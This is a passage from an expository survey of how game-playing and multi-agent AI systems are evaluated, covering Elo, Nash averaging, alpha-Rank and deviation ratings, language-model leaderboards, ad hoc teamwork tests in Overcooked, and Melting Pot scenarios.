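*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built with newer language models against the same bots, and these agents still scored below Greenberg. An agent that used the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 to predict moves had an aggregate score of 126.0. In another method, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote whole strategies as computer code, and the best version scored 122.1. Both models date from 2025 and neither was specially trained for the game, so these scores are weak evidence about the limits of current systems.

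### Why one rating cannot describe a cycle

The aggregate score ranks agents by two facts about their results. Most competitive games use something simpler, the Elo rating, which gives each player one number. If players *i* and *j* have ratings *r*ᵢ and *r*ⱼ, the predicted probability that *i* wins is

*P*(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*r*ⱼ − *r*ᵢ)/400))

A player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about 91% of the time. After each game, the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and the change is larger when the result is unexpected.

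Elo predicts a result only from the difference between two ratings, so it can't represent a cycle. If it favours A over B and B over C, then A has a higher rating than C, so it must also favour A over C, even if C always beats A. Rock, paper and scissors all end up with the same rating, so Elo gives each a 50% chance of beating either of the others, although paper always beats rock.

Earlier researchers had found a cycle among three Go programs: a version of AlphaGo built on a value network, another built on a policy network, and an older program called Zen. Balduzzi and colleagues compared Elo's predictions for these programs with the actual results.

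| Pairing | Games won by the program named first | Elo's prediction | Prediction with two extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value AlphaGo against policy AlphaGo | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| Policy AlphaGo against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against value AlphaGo | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo picks the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings. The last column comes from a method that Balduzzi and colleagues call multidimensional Elo, which gives each program a rating and two coordinates on a plane. A program gains an advantage over those less than half a turn anticlockwise from it, so three equally rated programs spaced evenly around a circle beat one another in a cycle. Balduzzi and colleagues fitted the method to eight programs, using 24 adjustable numbers for 28 pairings. A closer fit is therefore partly to be expected, and the comparison doesn't test how well the method would predict results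 against new opponents.

Cycles less complete than rock-paper-scissors also affect ratings. *CHSM8* (2026), a study of chess-playing neural networks, first rated each model by its results against one opponent, a deliberately weakened version of the chess engine Stockfish. It then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each player a single strength, to all 64,746 games at once. The study's own models gained about 115 points, while models that had done especially well against the weakened engine dropped. The order at the top stayed the same. Because a single strength per player could not account for the remaining cycles, *CHSM8* warns that its margins of error are too narrow and that the ranking is more reliable than the ratings.

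### Nash averaging

Copying one agent in a cycle distorts total scores as well as Elo ratings. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 1 point, all three have a total of zero. Adding an exact copy of C raises B's total to 1 and lowers A's to −1.

| | against A | against B | against C | against copy of C | Plain total | Nash average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
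| B | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| *Nash weight of this opponent* | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | | |

B now leads and A is last, although nobody has learned anything new about them. To prevent this, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed *Nash averaging*, which replaces the equal weights with weights computed from the payoff table.

The weights come from an imagined game between two managers. Each manager sets the probability of sending each agent on a team to play, and the payoff table gives the result. A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices that neither manager can improve on alone. Because one manager's gain is the other's loss, no agent can beat the equilibrium team on average. An agent's Nash average is its average score against that team.

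Suppose A, B and C are the only agents, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be their shares of the team. A's average against the team is *b* − *c*, B's is *c* − *a* and C's is *a* − *b*. At least one of these is positive unless the shares are equal, so each agent gets a third, as with random play in rock-paper-scissors.

With the copy present, A and B still get a third of the weight each, and the remaining third can go to C, its copy, or any mixture of the two. Balduzzi and colleagues choose the equilibrium with maximum *entropy*, which spreads the weight most evenly and so gives C and its copy a sixth each. A then scores 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/6 = 0, B scores −1/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 0, and C and its copy each score 1/3 − 1/3 = 0. Adding more copies of C would not change these scores, because all the copies would share the same third.

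If one agent beats all the others, it gets all the weight, and every other agent's Nash average is its result against that agent. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore argue that evaluators can include every agent they have, since weak or duplicate entries can't distort the result.

### alpha-Rank

Nash averaging only works for games between two players with opposed interests. Other games may have several equilibria that give the same agent different scores, and finding even one can take an impractical amount of computing. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) avoids using Nash equilibria. It models a population for each role in the game, such as buyer and seller, in which successful strategies spread by imitation. A strategy ranks higher the more time the populations spend playing it.

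The calculation has five steps.

1. List every possible state. A state gives one strategy to each role, and every member of that role's population plays it.
2. Introduce a mutant. One member of one population switches to another strategy, with every possible switch equally likely.
3. Let members of that population imitate one another. If Δ is the mutant's payoff minus the payoff of the old strategy, a member who compares the two adopts the mutant strategy with probability 1/(1 + exp(−αΔ)), where exp(*z*) is the number *e* raised to the power *z*. The constant α sets how strongly payoffs drive imitation.
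4. Calculate the chance that the mutant strategy eventually takes over the population. For a population of *m* members, it is (1 − exp(−αΔ)) / (1 − exp(−*m*αΔ)), or 1/*m* if the payoffs are equal.
5. Treat these chances as the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and calculate what share of the time the process spends in each state in the long run.

This process is a *Markov chain*, meaning that the next state depends only on the current one. Mutations are so rare in the model that each mutant strategy takes over or dies out before another appears, so there is no need to track mixed populations.

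Rock-paper-scissors needs only one population, because both players have the same role. With 50 members and α = 0.1, the values Omidshafiei and colleagues use in their examples, a paper-playing mutant in a population of rock players earns 1 while the others earn −1, and has about an 18% chance of taking over. A mutant with no advantage would have a 2% chance, and a scissors player among rock players about 1 in 100,000. The population therefore moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, a cycle that Elo ratings don't show, and spends a third of its time on each.

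A state can list one strategy for each of any number of roles, and each role can have its own payoffs. In the Battle of the Sexes, two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other the movies. The process spends half its time with both at the opera and half with both at the movies. The ranking therefore orders combinations of strategies, which suits this game because going to the opera is only a good strategy if the other person goes too.

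Omidshafiei and colleagues show that computing time grows manageably with the number of combinations, but that number grows very quickly. Ten strategies in each of six roles already make a million combinations, and each one needs a payoff estimate. The ranking also depends on α. *OpenSpiel* (2019), which documents a software library that includes the method, calls for a sufficiently high value. *α^α-Rank* (2019) explains that a high α leaves almost no chance that a worse strategy replaces a better one. At that setting, however, the direction of a payoff difference matters far more than its size, so winning by 1 point can count nearly the same as winning by 1,000.

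alpha-Rank also fails the copying test. In the example with A, B, C and a copy of C, the population can leave A for either C or the copy, so it leaves A twice as often as before. When α is high, it spends 40% of its time on B and 20% on each of the others. B comes out on top, as it did with plain totals.

### Opponents that receive no weight

Nash averaging passes the copying test but can give no weight to opponents that matter in practice. An agent receives weight only if it breaks even against the equilibrium team. RockBot is unlikely to receive any in a population with several good predictors, because they beat it on nearly every throw. If it receives none, an agent's ability to exploit a predictable opponent has no effect on its Nash average, even though that ability matters to a developer whose agent will meet many such opponents.

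Hennes and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write strategies aimed at an equilibrium. Their method builds up a collection of strategies, finds the equilibrium among them, and has the model write a new program to beat it. The most powerful search procedure produced strategies with an exploitability of only 25.2, but their population return was 50.5. A less thorough search produced strategies with a higher exploitability, 37.7, and a much higher population return, 159.8. Hennes and colleagues attribute the difference to the small share that weak opponents have in the equilibrium, which means that a search aimed at the equilibrium gains little from learning to exploit them.

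Nash averaging of fixed tasks raises a similar problem. Balduzzi and colleagues applied it to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with one side choosing agents and the other choosing the games on which they do worst. Human players tied for first place with the best programs, which the researchers took as evidence that the usual collection of games is skewed towards those that programs play well. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects to this "adversarial task selection" because the equilibrium may give weight to only some of the tasks. It also finds that requiring the ranking to stay the same when tasks are copied leads to counter-intuitive results.

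Whether a ranking should ignore copies depends on why they are there. If a team entered the same program many times, as the Southampton team could have done in the 2004 Prisoner's Dilemma contest, a fair ranking should ignore the duplicates. But if C appears twice because it is twice as popular as the others, a deployed agent will meet it more often, and B's advantage over C is worth having. The payoff table doesn't record why C appears twice. Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes control away from users, who may have good reasons to prefer other weights.

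Small errors in estimated payoffs can also change scores a lot. Suppose A beats B by 1.5 points, B beats C by 1.5, and C beats A by a tiny margin. The equilibrium gives A and C almost half the weight each, and all three agents score 0. If A beats C by a tiny margin instead, A takes all the weight and B's score drops to −1.5, even though B's own results are the same. Evaluators estimate payoffs from a limited number of games, so they may not know which of two closely matched agents is better. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) studies the problem of limited data for alpha-Rank.

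A smoother equilibrium reduces this sensitivity. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) adds a penalty to the equilibrium calculation that limits how far the weights can move when the payoffs change. A smaller penalty lets them move further. Balduzzi and colleagues had considered and rejected a related kind of smoothing because it lets copies of an agent affect the result again. An evaluator may have to choose between a ranking that ignores copies and one that is stable when two agents are nearly tied.

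Nash averaging is most useful as a check on a plain average. If the two disagree, duplicated or very weak opponents may be driving the plain average, and the evaluator should look at the payoff table before deciding whether to keep them.

### Leaderboards for language models

These problems extend beyond games because the best-known rankings of language models use the same mathematics. On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, sees answers from two models and votes for one. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), the site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model, counts a tie as both a win and a loss, and rescales the scores to look like Elo ratings.

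Votes can form a cycle even if every voter is consistent. Suppose three voters rank X, Y and Z in the orders X-Y-Z, Y-Z-X and Z-X-Y. Two of the three prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z, and two prefer Z to X. To handle such cycles, Ma and colleagues compute a separate equilibrium for each context, such as a type of prompt or group of users. They treat every model with positive weight in that equilibrium as a winner, so a context can have several winners instead of the single one at the top of a leaderboard.

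*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp et al., 2025) uses a simulation to show that the mix of prompts also affects how models rank. Each simulated model has a level of ability in several skills, and each prompt draws on those skills in different proportions. A model's advantage over a rival on a prompt is the difference in their abilities, weighted by those proportions. If coding makes up half of what the prompts demand and translation a tenth, one unit of improvement in coding raises a model's average result five times as much as one unit in translation.

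The researchers repeatedly added whichever new model would get the highest rating. Under Elo, the models became steadily more specialised in the skills that the starting prompts happened to favour. Adding the prompts that best separated the existing models made this worse, because those prompts tested the same skills. With equilibrium-based ratings, the models kept a broader range of skills. The simulated developers cared only about their rating, so the result shows a pressure on real developers but not how strongly they respond to it.

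Liu and colleagues then treated evaluation as a game with three players. A prompt player earns points by choosing prompts that separate the models, a "king" chooses a model to defend, and a "rebel" looks for a model that beats it. This game can have several equilibria, and the usual way of choosing among them, spreading weight as evenly as possible, no longer prevents copies from skewing the result. An even spread over two options, A and B, gives each half the weight, but if someone adds two copies of B, the three versions of B together get three-quarters. Liu and colleagues therefore developed a measure of evenness that treats identical or similar options as one. When they applied the method to real models, they used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge the answers, and they warn that it may have favoured its own answers.

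*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a rating method that ignores copies in games with any number of players and any mixture of interests. The method starts from a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a coordinator picks a combination of strategies, one for each player, at random from a known list. The list is an equilibrium if no player could expect to gain by deciding beforehand to ignore the coordinator and always play one particular strategy. A strategy's *deviation rating* is the average change in a player's payoff from always playing that strategy instead of following the coordinator, so it is never above zero, and a rating closer to zero is better.

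Many lists usually satisfy the condition. The method chooses the one that minimises the gain from the most profitable deviation, and fixes the ratings of the strategies that prevent this gain from going lower. It repeats this for the remaining strategies until all have ratings. Each round is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently. Copying a strategy only repeats an existing condition, so it can't change any rating. In two-player games with opposed interests, the ratings match those from Nash averaging apart from a constant.

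Marris and colleagues also tested whether the ratings help improve a population. They started with eight random strategies for each player and repeatedly replaced the lowest-rated quarter with new random ones. They measured how far each population was from an equilibrium of the full game. Plain averages and deviation ratings both brought the population closer in a game of opposed interests, but only deviation ratings did so in a game with mixed interests.

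They applied the method to LiveBench, a set of 18 language-model tasks, using data from August 2024. Elo and plain averages produced almost the same ranking as each other. Deviation ratings put four models joint first: GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Different tasks put each model there, such as code generation for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and summarising for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

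The four-way tie is a fair description for someone with no particular use in mind. It would mislead a company that only needs summaries, because the method gives most weight to the tasks that best separate the leading models, whether or not anyone needs those tasks done. The scores for summarising would be more useful to that company.

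## Unfamiliar teammates in cooperative games

Tests of cooperation pair an agent with partners that are trying to score well but that it has never played with before. In a competitive game such as rock-paper-scissors, a tester can search for the opponent that beats an agent by the most. That search is useless when two players share one score, because a partner that doesn't cooperate can keep any agent's score at zero.

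Agents often fail these tests because there are many good ways to cooperate and they have learned only one. Driving on the right works if everyone does it, and so does driving on the left. Researchers call such a shared way of acting a *convention*. Suppose two players each choose one of eight actions and score a point only if they match. A pair that trains together soon matches every time. If a second pair trains separately and settles on an action at random, a player from the first pair has a one-in-eight chance of matching a player from the second. *Ad hoc teamwork* is the problem of cooperating with capable strangers without agreeing on a convention beforehand.

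### Overcooked and Fictitious Co-Play

Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, is one of the most widely used tests of ad hoc teamwork. In the research version, two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and carry it to the serving counter. The team gets 20 points for each soup it serves and nothing for the earlier tasks. The cooks can divide the work in many ways, and in a kitchen with a narrow corridor they also have to agree on who gives way.

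In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), DJ Strouse and colleagues proposed a simple way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar partners. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains several teams separately from different random starting points. It saves copies of each team at several stages of training, so the collection includes both unskilled and skilled partners. The focal agent then trains with the whole collection. In Overcooked, this agent scored higher than the alternatives with both held-out agents and people, and the people preferred playing with it.

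### Unit tests for single situations

An agent can score well on average and still fail badly in rare situations. Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021) argue in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents* that testing with human players does not solve this problem, because a study of reasonable size would miss most of those situations. In their early trials, people's behaviour varied so much that the team would have needed huge samples to learn anything.

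In software engineering, programmers write *unit tests* that each check one small part of a program. Tests based on this idea each put the focal agent in a particular situation in Overcooked and check whether it does the right thing within a time limit.

| Kind of test | Example | Correct response | Score of a hand-written planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual situation | A finished soup is sitting on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it | 86% |
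| Unusual partner | The partner insists on delivering a soup and the focal agent is in its way | Move aside | 95% |
| Unusual partner, memory needed | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks | 75% |

The team began by listing situations that a good cook should be able to handle. They then watched and played with trained agents to find more, and dropped any situation in which a person couldn't say what the right action was. They wrote several versions of each test with the cooks and objects in different places, because such small changes can change what a trained agent does. An agent's score is the share of 50 attempts that it passes.

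The planner in the last column lists the jobs to be done, picks one and works out a route. Knott and colleagues used it to check that the tests were reasonable, and it did well. It scored 75% on the memory tests even though it remembers only whether it is stuck, in which case it moves at random. An agent can therefore pass many of these tests without working out what kind of partner it has.

None of the agents trained by reinforcement learning scored above 65%. The team also measured each agent's average reward with 20 held-out partners, ten of them imitators of human play and ten of them versions of the planner with different settings. The two measures often disagreed:

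- Some agents began their training episodes from situations recorded in games between people. This raised their unit-test scores, but their average reward stayed the same if they trained with imitators and fell if they trained with planners.
- Agents that trained with a mixture of imitators and planners earned a much higher average reward than agents that trained with imitators alone. Their unit-test scores were about the same.
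- An agent that trained with one planner earned nearly the same average reward as an agent that trained with one imitator. It did better in unusual situations, although this advantage disappeared when both also trained from the recorded situations.

Knott and colleagues think the mixture of training partners did well on average reward because the 20 held-out partners were the same mixture. The higher reward may therefore show only that the training partners resembled the test partners. The unit tests were less affected by this similarity, but they count each situation equally, however often it comes up, so a developer also needs the average reward to know how much the failures lower it.

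### How JaxAHT makes its teammates

A unit test needs a situation with one right answer, and much of teamwork doesn't have one. If a pot is empty and the partner is holding nothing, fetching an onion and fetching a dish may both be sensible, depending on what the partner tends to do. *JaxAHT* (Wang, Fernandez and colleagues, 2026), a software library released in September, instead tests agents over whole episodes with a shared set of held-out teammates. It covers Overcooked, Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid, and Hanabi, a card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from their partners.

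Some of the teammates follow rules that the researchers wrote or took from earlier work. In Overcooked, one scripted teammate brings onions to the pots, another handles dishes and deliveries, and a third does the whole job alone. Each has an adjustable chance of leaving things on a counter instead of using them immediately. In Foraging, one scripted teammate always goes for the nearest food, and another waits for its partner to take up position before it moves.

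Reinforcement learning produces a second group of teammates. Some come from ordinary self-play, and others come from BRDiv, which trains teammates to be hard to substitute for one another. BRDiv trains a group of teammates together with a best response to each. It rewards high scores when a teammate plays with its own best response and low scores when it plays with another teammate's. However, a teammate can also lower the second score by sabotaging partners it doesn't recognise. CoMeDi reduces this risk by also training teammates to keep cooperating after a game has begun with a partly mismatched partner.

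The third group consists of agents trained on human play. For Overcooked, the researchers trained imitators on existing records of people playing together. For Foraging, they recruited 180 people to play with bots, kept 1,299 of the games, and trained an agent to score well while staying close to what the people did.

### Scoring against the best response

A score of 100 points with a slow teammate may be excellent, while 100 points with a fast one may be poor. *JaxAHT* therefore divides each score by the best score available with that teammate, a correction that an earlier toolkit, ZSCEval, had introduced:

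normalised score = *J*(*f*, *t*) / *J*(BR(*t*), *t*)

Here *J*(*f*, *t*) is the average team score when focal agent *f* plays with teammate *t*, and BR(*t*) is the best response to *t*.

For some of the Foraging scripts, the researchers could program a perfect partner, so they knew the best score exactly. To estimate it for every other teammate, they trained a new agent with only that teammate for 10 million time steps, using a standard learning algorithm called PPO. They then paired every best response with every teammate and used the highest score reached with each teammate as that teammate's best score.

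The table below illustrates this with invented numbers for three Overcooked teammates. Each cell gives the points scored, with the normalised score in brackets.

| Teammate | Best response to onion carrier | Best response to dish carrier | Best response to all-rounder | Focal agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onion carrier | 160 (1.00) | 0 (0.00) | 80 (0.50) | 80 (0.50) |
| Dish carrier | 0 (0.00) | 200 (1.00) | 120 (0.60) | 100 (0.50) |
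| All-rounder | 60 (0.60) | 70 (0.70) | 100 (1.00) | 90 (0.90) |
| *Average normalised score* | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The focal agent scores the most points with the dish carrier, but that is only half of the 200 available with that teammate. With the all-rounder, it scores 90% of the available points.

The first three columns also show whether the teammates need different things from a partner. Each teammate scores 1.00 with its own best response (the diagonal), and the other six pairings average 0.40. The best response to the onion carrier has learned to handle dishes and never fetches onions, so when it plays with the dish carrier, nobody fills the pots. If all three teammates had needed the same thing, the other six scores would also have been close to 1.00.

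The best response to the all-rounder, shown in the bottom row, learned with only one teammate but averages 0.70, higher than the focal agent's 0.63. Without this comparison, a tester might take 0.63 as evidence that the focal agent adapts to strangers.

In the real tables, the scores on the diagonal are generally higher than the rest. But some groups of teammates also do well with one another's best responses, particularly teammates from the same training method. The library weights every teammate equally in its average, so a group of similar teammates counts several times, as copies do in a plain average of rock-paper-scissors results.

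### Why the researchers also compared trajectories

Two teammates that behave almost identically can also produce low scores off the diagonal. Suppose two dish carriers differ only in that one pauses for a step before picking up a dish. An agent trained with just one of them may time its moves so exactly that it collides with the other. The two teammates would then appear to need different partners, when the real cause of the low scores is that the best responses are brittle.

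To check for this, the researchers compared *trajectories*, the step-by-step records of what both players saw and did. They trained a neural network to identify which teammate and best response had produced a given record, and plotted the network's internal representation of each record as a point on a plane. In one Overcooked kitchen, Coordination Ring, the points for different pairs fell in mostly separate regions, which suggests the pairs behave differently.

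The plot is weaker evidence than it looks, because each record includes the best response's moves as well as the teammate's. Two identical teammates could end up in separate regions if their partners moved differently. The network also learned to find any difference that helped it tell the pairs apart, even if that difference was unimportant for cooperation. Pairing all the teammates with the same partner and comparing only the teammates' moves would be a stricter test.

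### When the best response is not the best

The researchers used their teammates to compare methods of training agents for ad hoc teamwork. They fixed how much training each method got and chose its settings using a separate set of validation teammates. No method came first in every game. Fictitious Co-Play, CoMeDi and a newer method called ROTATE were the strongest overall, and each won at least one task. The researchers were surprised that Fictitious Co-Play did so well, because later methods were meant to overcome its limitations. They suggest that earlier comparisons may have controlled less carefully for the amount of computing each method used.

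The comparison also revealed a problem with the scoring. Some agents did better with a teammate than the best response trained only with that teammate. The researchers think these agents had learned skills from playing with many partners that were hard to learn from one difficult teammate. They raised the best-response scores to match, but the highest achievable scores could be higher still.

An error of this kind makes agents look better than they are. If the highest possible score with the dish carrier were really 250 points, the focal agent's normalised score would be 0.40 instead of 0.50. Such errors can also make teammates look more alike. Suppose the best response to the dish carrier had trained badly and scored only 100 with it. The best recorded score would then be the 120 points from the all-rounder's best response, and the dish carrier's row would be 0.00, 0.83 and 1.00. The dish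 carrier and the all-rounder would appear to do best with the same partner, although neither teammate had changed. Such a table therefore measures how well the best responses were trained as well as how diverse the teammates are.

### New teammates and new kitchens

In the JaxAHT comparison, agents meet new teammates in the kitchens where they trained. *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents ICRL4AHT, a benchmark that also tests agents in new kitchens. It uses a harder version of Overcooked in which cooks see only the 5-by-5 grid of squares around them, the recipe can change after each correct delivery, and a wrong delivery loses 20 points.

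The tested agents are sequence models, which choose each move from a record of recent moves. Their parameters stay fixed during the test, so they can adapt to a teammate only by using this record. They trained with teammates made by reinforcement learning and were tested with four families of scripted teammates. The least helpful family, H1, does little without a partner's support, while the most helpful, H4, can run the kitchen by itself.

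| Average score | Familiar kitchens, new teammates | New kitchens, new teammates |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm Distillation | 8.1 | 2.6 |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | 7.4 | 6.9 |
| Random moves | 7.4 | 8.0 |

Algorithm Distillation learns from records of other agents improving with practice, and the Decision-Pretrained Transformer learns from examples of expert moves. Neither did clearly better than an agent that moved at random.

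Scores depended on the teammate more than the overall averages show. Algorithm Distillation averaged about 27 points with H4 over the six familiar kitchens, but less than 2 with the other three families. In four of those kitchens, both trained agents scored exactly 40 with H4, which is two deliveries. The random agent scored between 35 and 40 there, so H4 was evidently making the deliveries without help. With H1, the trained agents scored zero in the same four kitchens. In a fifth, they scored −18.0 and −23.4 with H1, worse than the random agent, which scored zero.

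Dividing scores by the best response's score would not correct for a teammate like H4, because even the random agent would get a normalised score near 1. Testers also need a random baseline to see which teammates leave the focal agent something to do. H1 presents the opposite problem. Because the main results are raw scores, a zero with H1 could mean that the agents played badly or that no partner could have achieved much.

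The table can't show how much a new kitchen alone hurts performance, because the teammates are new in both columns and the second column also uses a different set of kitchens. A test in new kitchens with familiar teammates would help separate the two effects.

Jing and colleagues also checked whether agents learned during the test. Each agent played 100 episodes with the same teammate, and scores were hardly higher in the last 20 than in the first 20. Scores that stayed at 40 points with H4 are weak evidence against learning, since there may have been little left to gain. The kitchens where agents kept losing points with H1 are stronger evidence. Larger models and longer records did not change the overall pattern.

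### Partners that can also adapt

Jing and colleagues kept each teammate's strategy fixed so that only the focal agent could adapt. But many real partners would be willing to change too. A cook, for example, may accept a better division of labour if a colleague suggests it. Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, point out that an agent trained only with inflexible partners learns to follow whatever its partner does, even when the partner could have done something better.

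The experiments used three tasks. In the matching game, two players each choose one of eight actions, 20 times, and score whenever their choices match. In the rendezvous task, they have to meet at one of six landmarks, and in Task-Relay, they build an object together using one of five methods. In the versions described here, each action, landmark or method is worth a different amount, so some conventions are better than others.

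Each task has three test populations. Fixed partners follow one convention. Sampled partners are trained with reinforcement learning and can adapt to a few conventions but not all. Hand-coded partners can also adapt, but follow rules that the researchers wrote without reference to any training population. In the matching game, for example, a hand-coded partner repeats one action until the focal agent plays the only other action the partner knows, then plays that action from then on. A focal agent that immediately matches the first action will never find out that the partner can play another.

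Sriraman and colleagues' agent, also called ConventionPlay, trains with both fixed and partly adaptable partners. The table compares it with Fictitious Co-Play, giving scores as percentages of the best result possible with each partner. The testers had built the partners and knew which conventions each could follow, so they could determine that best result without training a new best response to every partner.

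| Task and agent | Fixed partners | Sampled adaptive partners | Hand-coded adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game: Fictitious Co-Play | 95 | 39 | 49 |
| Matching game: ConventionPlay | 86 | 81 | 51 |
| Rendezvous: Fictitious Co-Play | 87 | 75 | 63 |
| Rendezvous: ConventionPlay | 97 | 91 | 78 |
| Task-Relay: Fictitious Co-Play | 53 | 18 | 28 |
| Task-Relay: ConventionPlay | 63 | 67 | 68 |

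In the matching game, Fictitious Co-Play looks like the better agent when tested only with fixed partners, but with sampled partners it scores less than half as much as ConventionPlay. The sampled partners give ConventionPlay an advantage because they were made by the same procedure as its adaptable training partners. With hand-coded partners, ConventionPlay's lead in the matching game shrinks from 42 points to 2, which is within the variation between training runs. It keeps most of its lead in the other two tasks, although the Task-Relay results varied a lot from run to run. Tests without the hand-coded partners would not have shown this difference between the matching game and the other tasks.

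ConventionPlay does worse with fixed partners in the matching game because it tries other actions before matching its partner's. When the partner always plays the least valuable action, ConventionPlay takes three to six rounds to match it, while most other agents take one to three. ConventionPlay is 9 percentage points behind in the table, but when Sriraman and colleagues score it against the most that any pair could earn in the game, the gap is only 37.4 to 36.6. The gap shrinks because the rounds wasted on a low-value partner lose few points in total, though those points are a large share of what an agent could earn with that partner.

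The researchers also used tables of teammates to correct an uneven training population. In one version of the matching game, four conventions were equally valuable, but one was much easier to find, and self-play mostly found that one. When the researchers grouped agents with similar rows in the table and gave each group equal weight in training, the resulting agent scored up to 40% more with partners spread evenly over the four conventions. Test populations can become uneven in the same way if all the teammates come from self-play.

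### Do the test partners resemble people?

Hand-coded partners are independent of the focal agent's training, but their rules are much simpler than human behaviour. A person might try an alternative and go back, or copy a partner for a while and then lose patience. The hand-coded partner in the matching game switches only once. A good score with such partners shows that an agent can discover one kind of flexibility, but the agent may still do badly with people.

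Partners derived from human play come closer, although researchers' data selection can remove the people who are hardest to work with. For the Foraging games, the JaxAHT team excluded participants who waited on more than 15% of their moves, failed at more than 35% of them, or scored zero in at least five of their eight games. These exclusions are a sensible way to remove people who weren't trying, but they may also remove people who stop to think or find the controls difficult. One of the unit tests from 2021 specifically covers partners who stand still. Knott and colleagues also removed low-scoring human games before training their imitators.

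Imitators are also least reliable in unusual situations. Knott and colleagues had between 28 and 31 usable games for each of their four kitchens, and an imitator has nothing to copy when play moves outside those games. Its mistakes then lead to even less familiar situations. A high score with imitators is therefore better evidence about ordinary play with attentive people than about the rare cases that the unit tests cover.

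## Melting Pot and its background populations

Two cooks in Overcooked share one score, so they want the same thing. In many other situations, interests only partly overlap. Melting Pot, a set of tests that researchers at DeepMind and Google Brain released in 2021, covers pure cooperation, pure competition and many mixed cases in between. Leibo and colleagues summarise its design in a formula:

substrate + background population = scenario

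The *substrate* is the game's map, objects and rules, without its players. The *background population* is a set of ready-made agents, or bots. A *scenario* is a test in which the agents being evaluated, called focal agents, play alongside some of these bots. Developers can train their focal agents in the substrate as much as they like, but the agents never meet the bots before the test.

### Why new tests became cheap

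A new test for reinforcement learning usually requires a new computer game, which takes far more work than labelling another photograph for an image-recognition test. In a game with several players, a tester can create a new problem without building a new game by replacing the other players. For example, replacing helpful cooks with careless ones in a kitchen game creates a different test.

Reinforcement learning also makes the other players easier to produce. The designer decides how a bot should behave and rewards it for behaving that way. The software records events such as a player eating an apple, so the reward can be as simple as a point for each event. The bots have an easier learning problem than the focal agents, which see only the pixels around them and learn only from the game's own score. Leibo and colleagues made about 85 scenarios from 21 substrates, or roughly four per substrate.

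A person still has to think of each behaviour, so the bots cover only situations the designers imagined. The bots also come from one group's training methods, whereas many people wrote the entries in Axelrod's tournaments independently.

### One scenario from start to finish

Clean Up is a game for seven players with an orchard and a river. A player gets 1 point for each apple it eats. Pollution builds up in the river at a constant rate, which slows the growth of apples and, above a certain level of pollution, stops it completely. Players can clean the river, but only the part just in front of them, so they have to leave the orchard to do it. Everyone benefits from a clean river, but each player scores more if someone else cleans it.

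In one scenario, six focal agents play with a single bot called a suspicious reciprocator. It cleans only while at least two other players are cleaning, and otherwise tries to eat.

The designers could not easily describe this behaviour with one reward, because the right action depends on what the others are doing. They built such bots from two parts, a neural network and a short script. They trained the network to follow goals by switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for achieving the current one. The script chooses the goal according to what is happening in the game. For the suspicious reciprocator, it selects cleaning when two others are cleaning and eating otherwise.

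Before using any bot, the designers ran it for 10 to 30 episodes with other bots, usually including some it had trained with and some it hadn't. They rejected bots that failed to do what their training had rewarded.

Clean Up usually goes best with two cleaners, so focal agents that trained together may have learned to leave the river when they see a third. That habit fails with this bot, which joins when two others are cleaning and leaves when only one is. If two focal agents start cleaning, the bot joins them, and one focal agent sees three cleaners and leaves. The bot then leaves too, and the remaining agent can't keep the river clean alone. The focal agents do best by keeping two of their own at the river and accepting the bot as an unnecessary third.

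The other Clean Up scenarios from 2021 use the same river and orchard with different company.

| Focal agents | Bots | What the bots do | What the focal agents should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean and rarely eat | Eat |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Keep the river clean anyway |
| 3 | 4 | Switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, cleaning first | Clean when the bots eat, and eat when they clean |
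| 3 | 4 | The same, but eating first | The same, without retaliating for the bots' slow start |
| 6 | 1 | Cleans if at least one other player does | Always keep one agent cleaning |
| 5 | 2 | Clean if at least two other players do | Send two cleaners, then withdraw one when both bots have joined |

An agent that always eats would do well in the first scenario and badly in the second.

### Residents, visitors and copies

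Leibo and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. A way of driving that works for a few cars may cause trouble when everyone adopts it, so Melting Pot varies the share of focal agents.

In *resident mode*, focal agents outnumber the bots. These scenarios usually test whether the focal agents keep cooperating with each other when a few unfamiliar bots join them. In *visitor mode*, the bots outnumber the focal agents, and the scenarios often test whether a focal agent can recognise and follow the bots' convention. Some scenarios have equal numbers of each.

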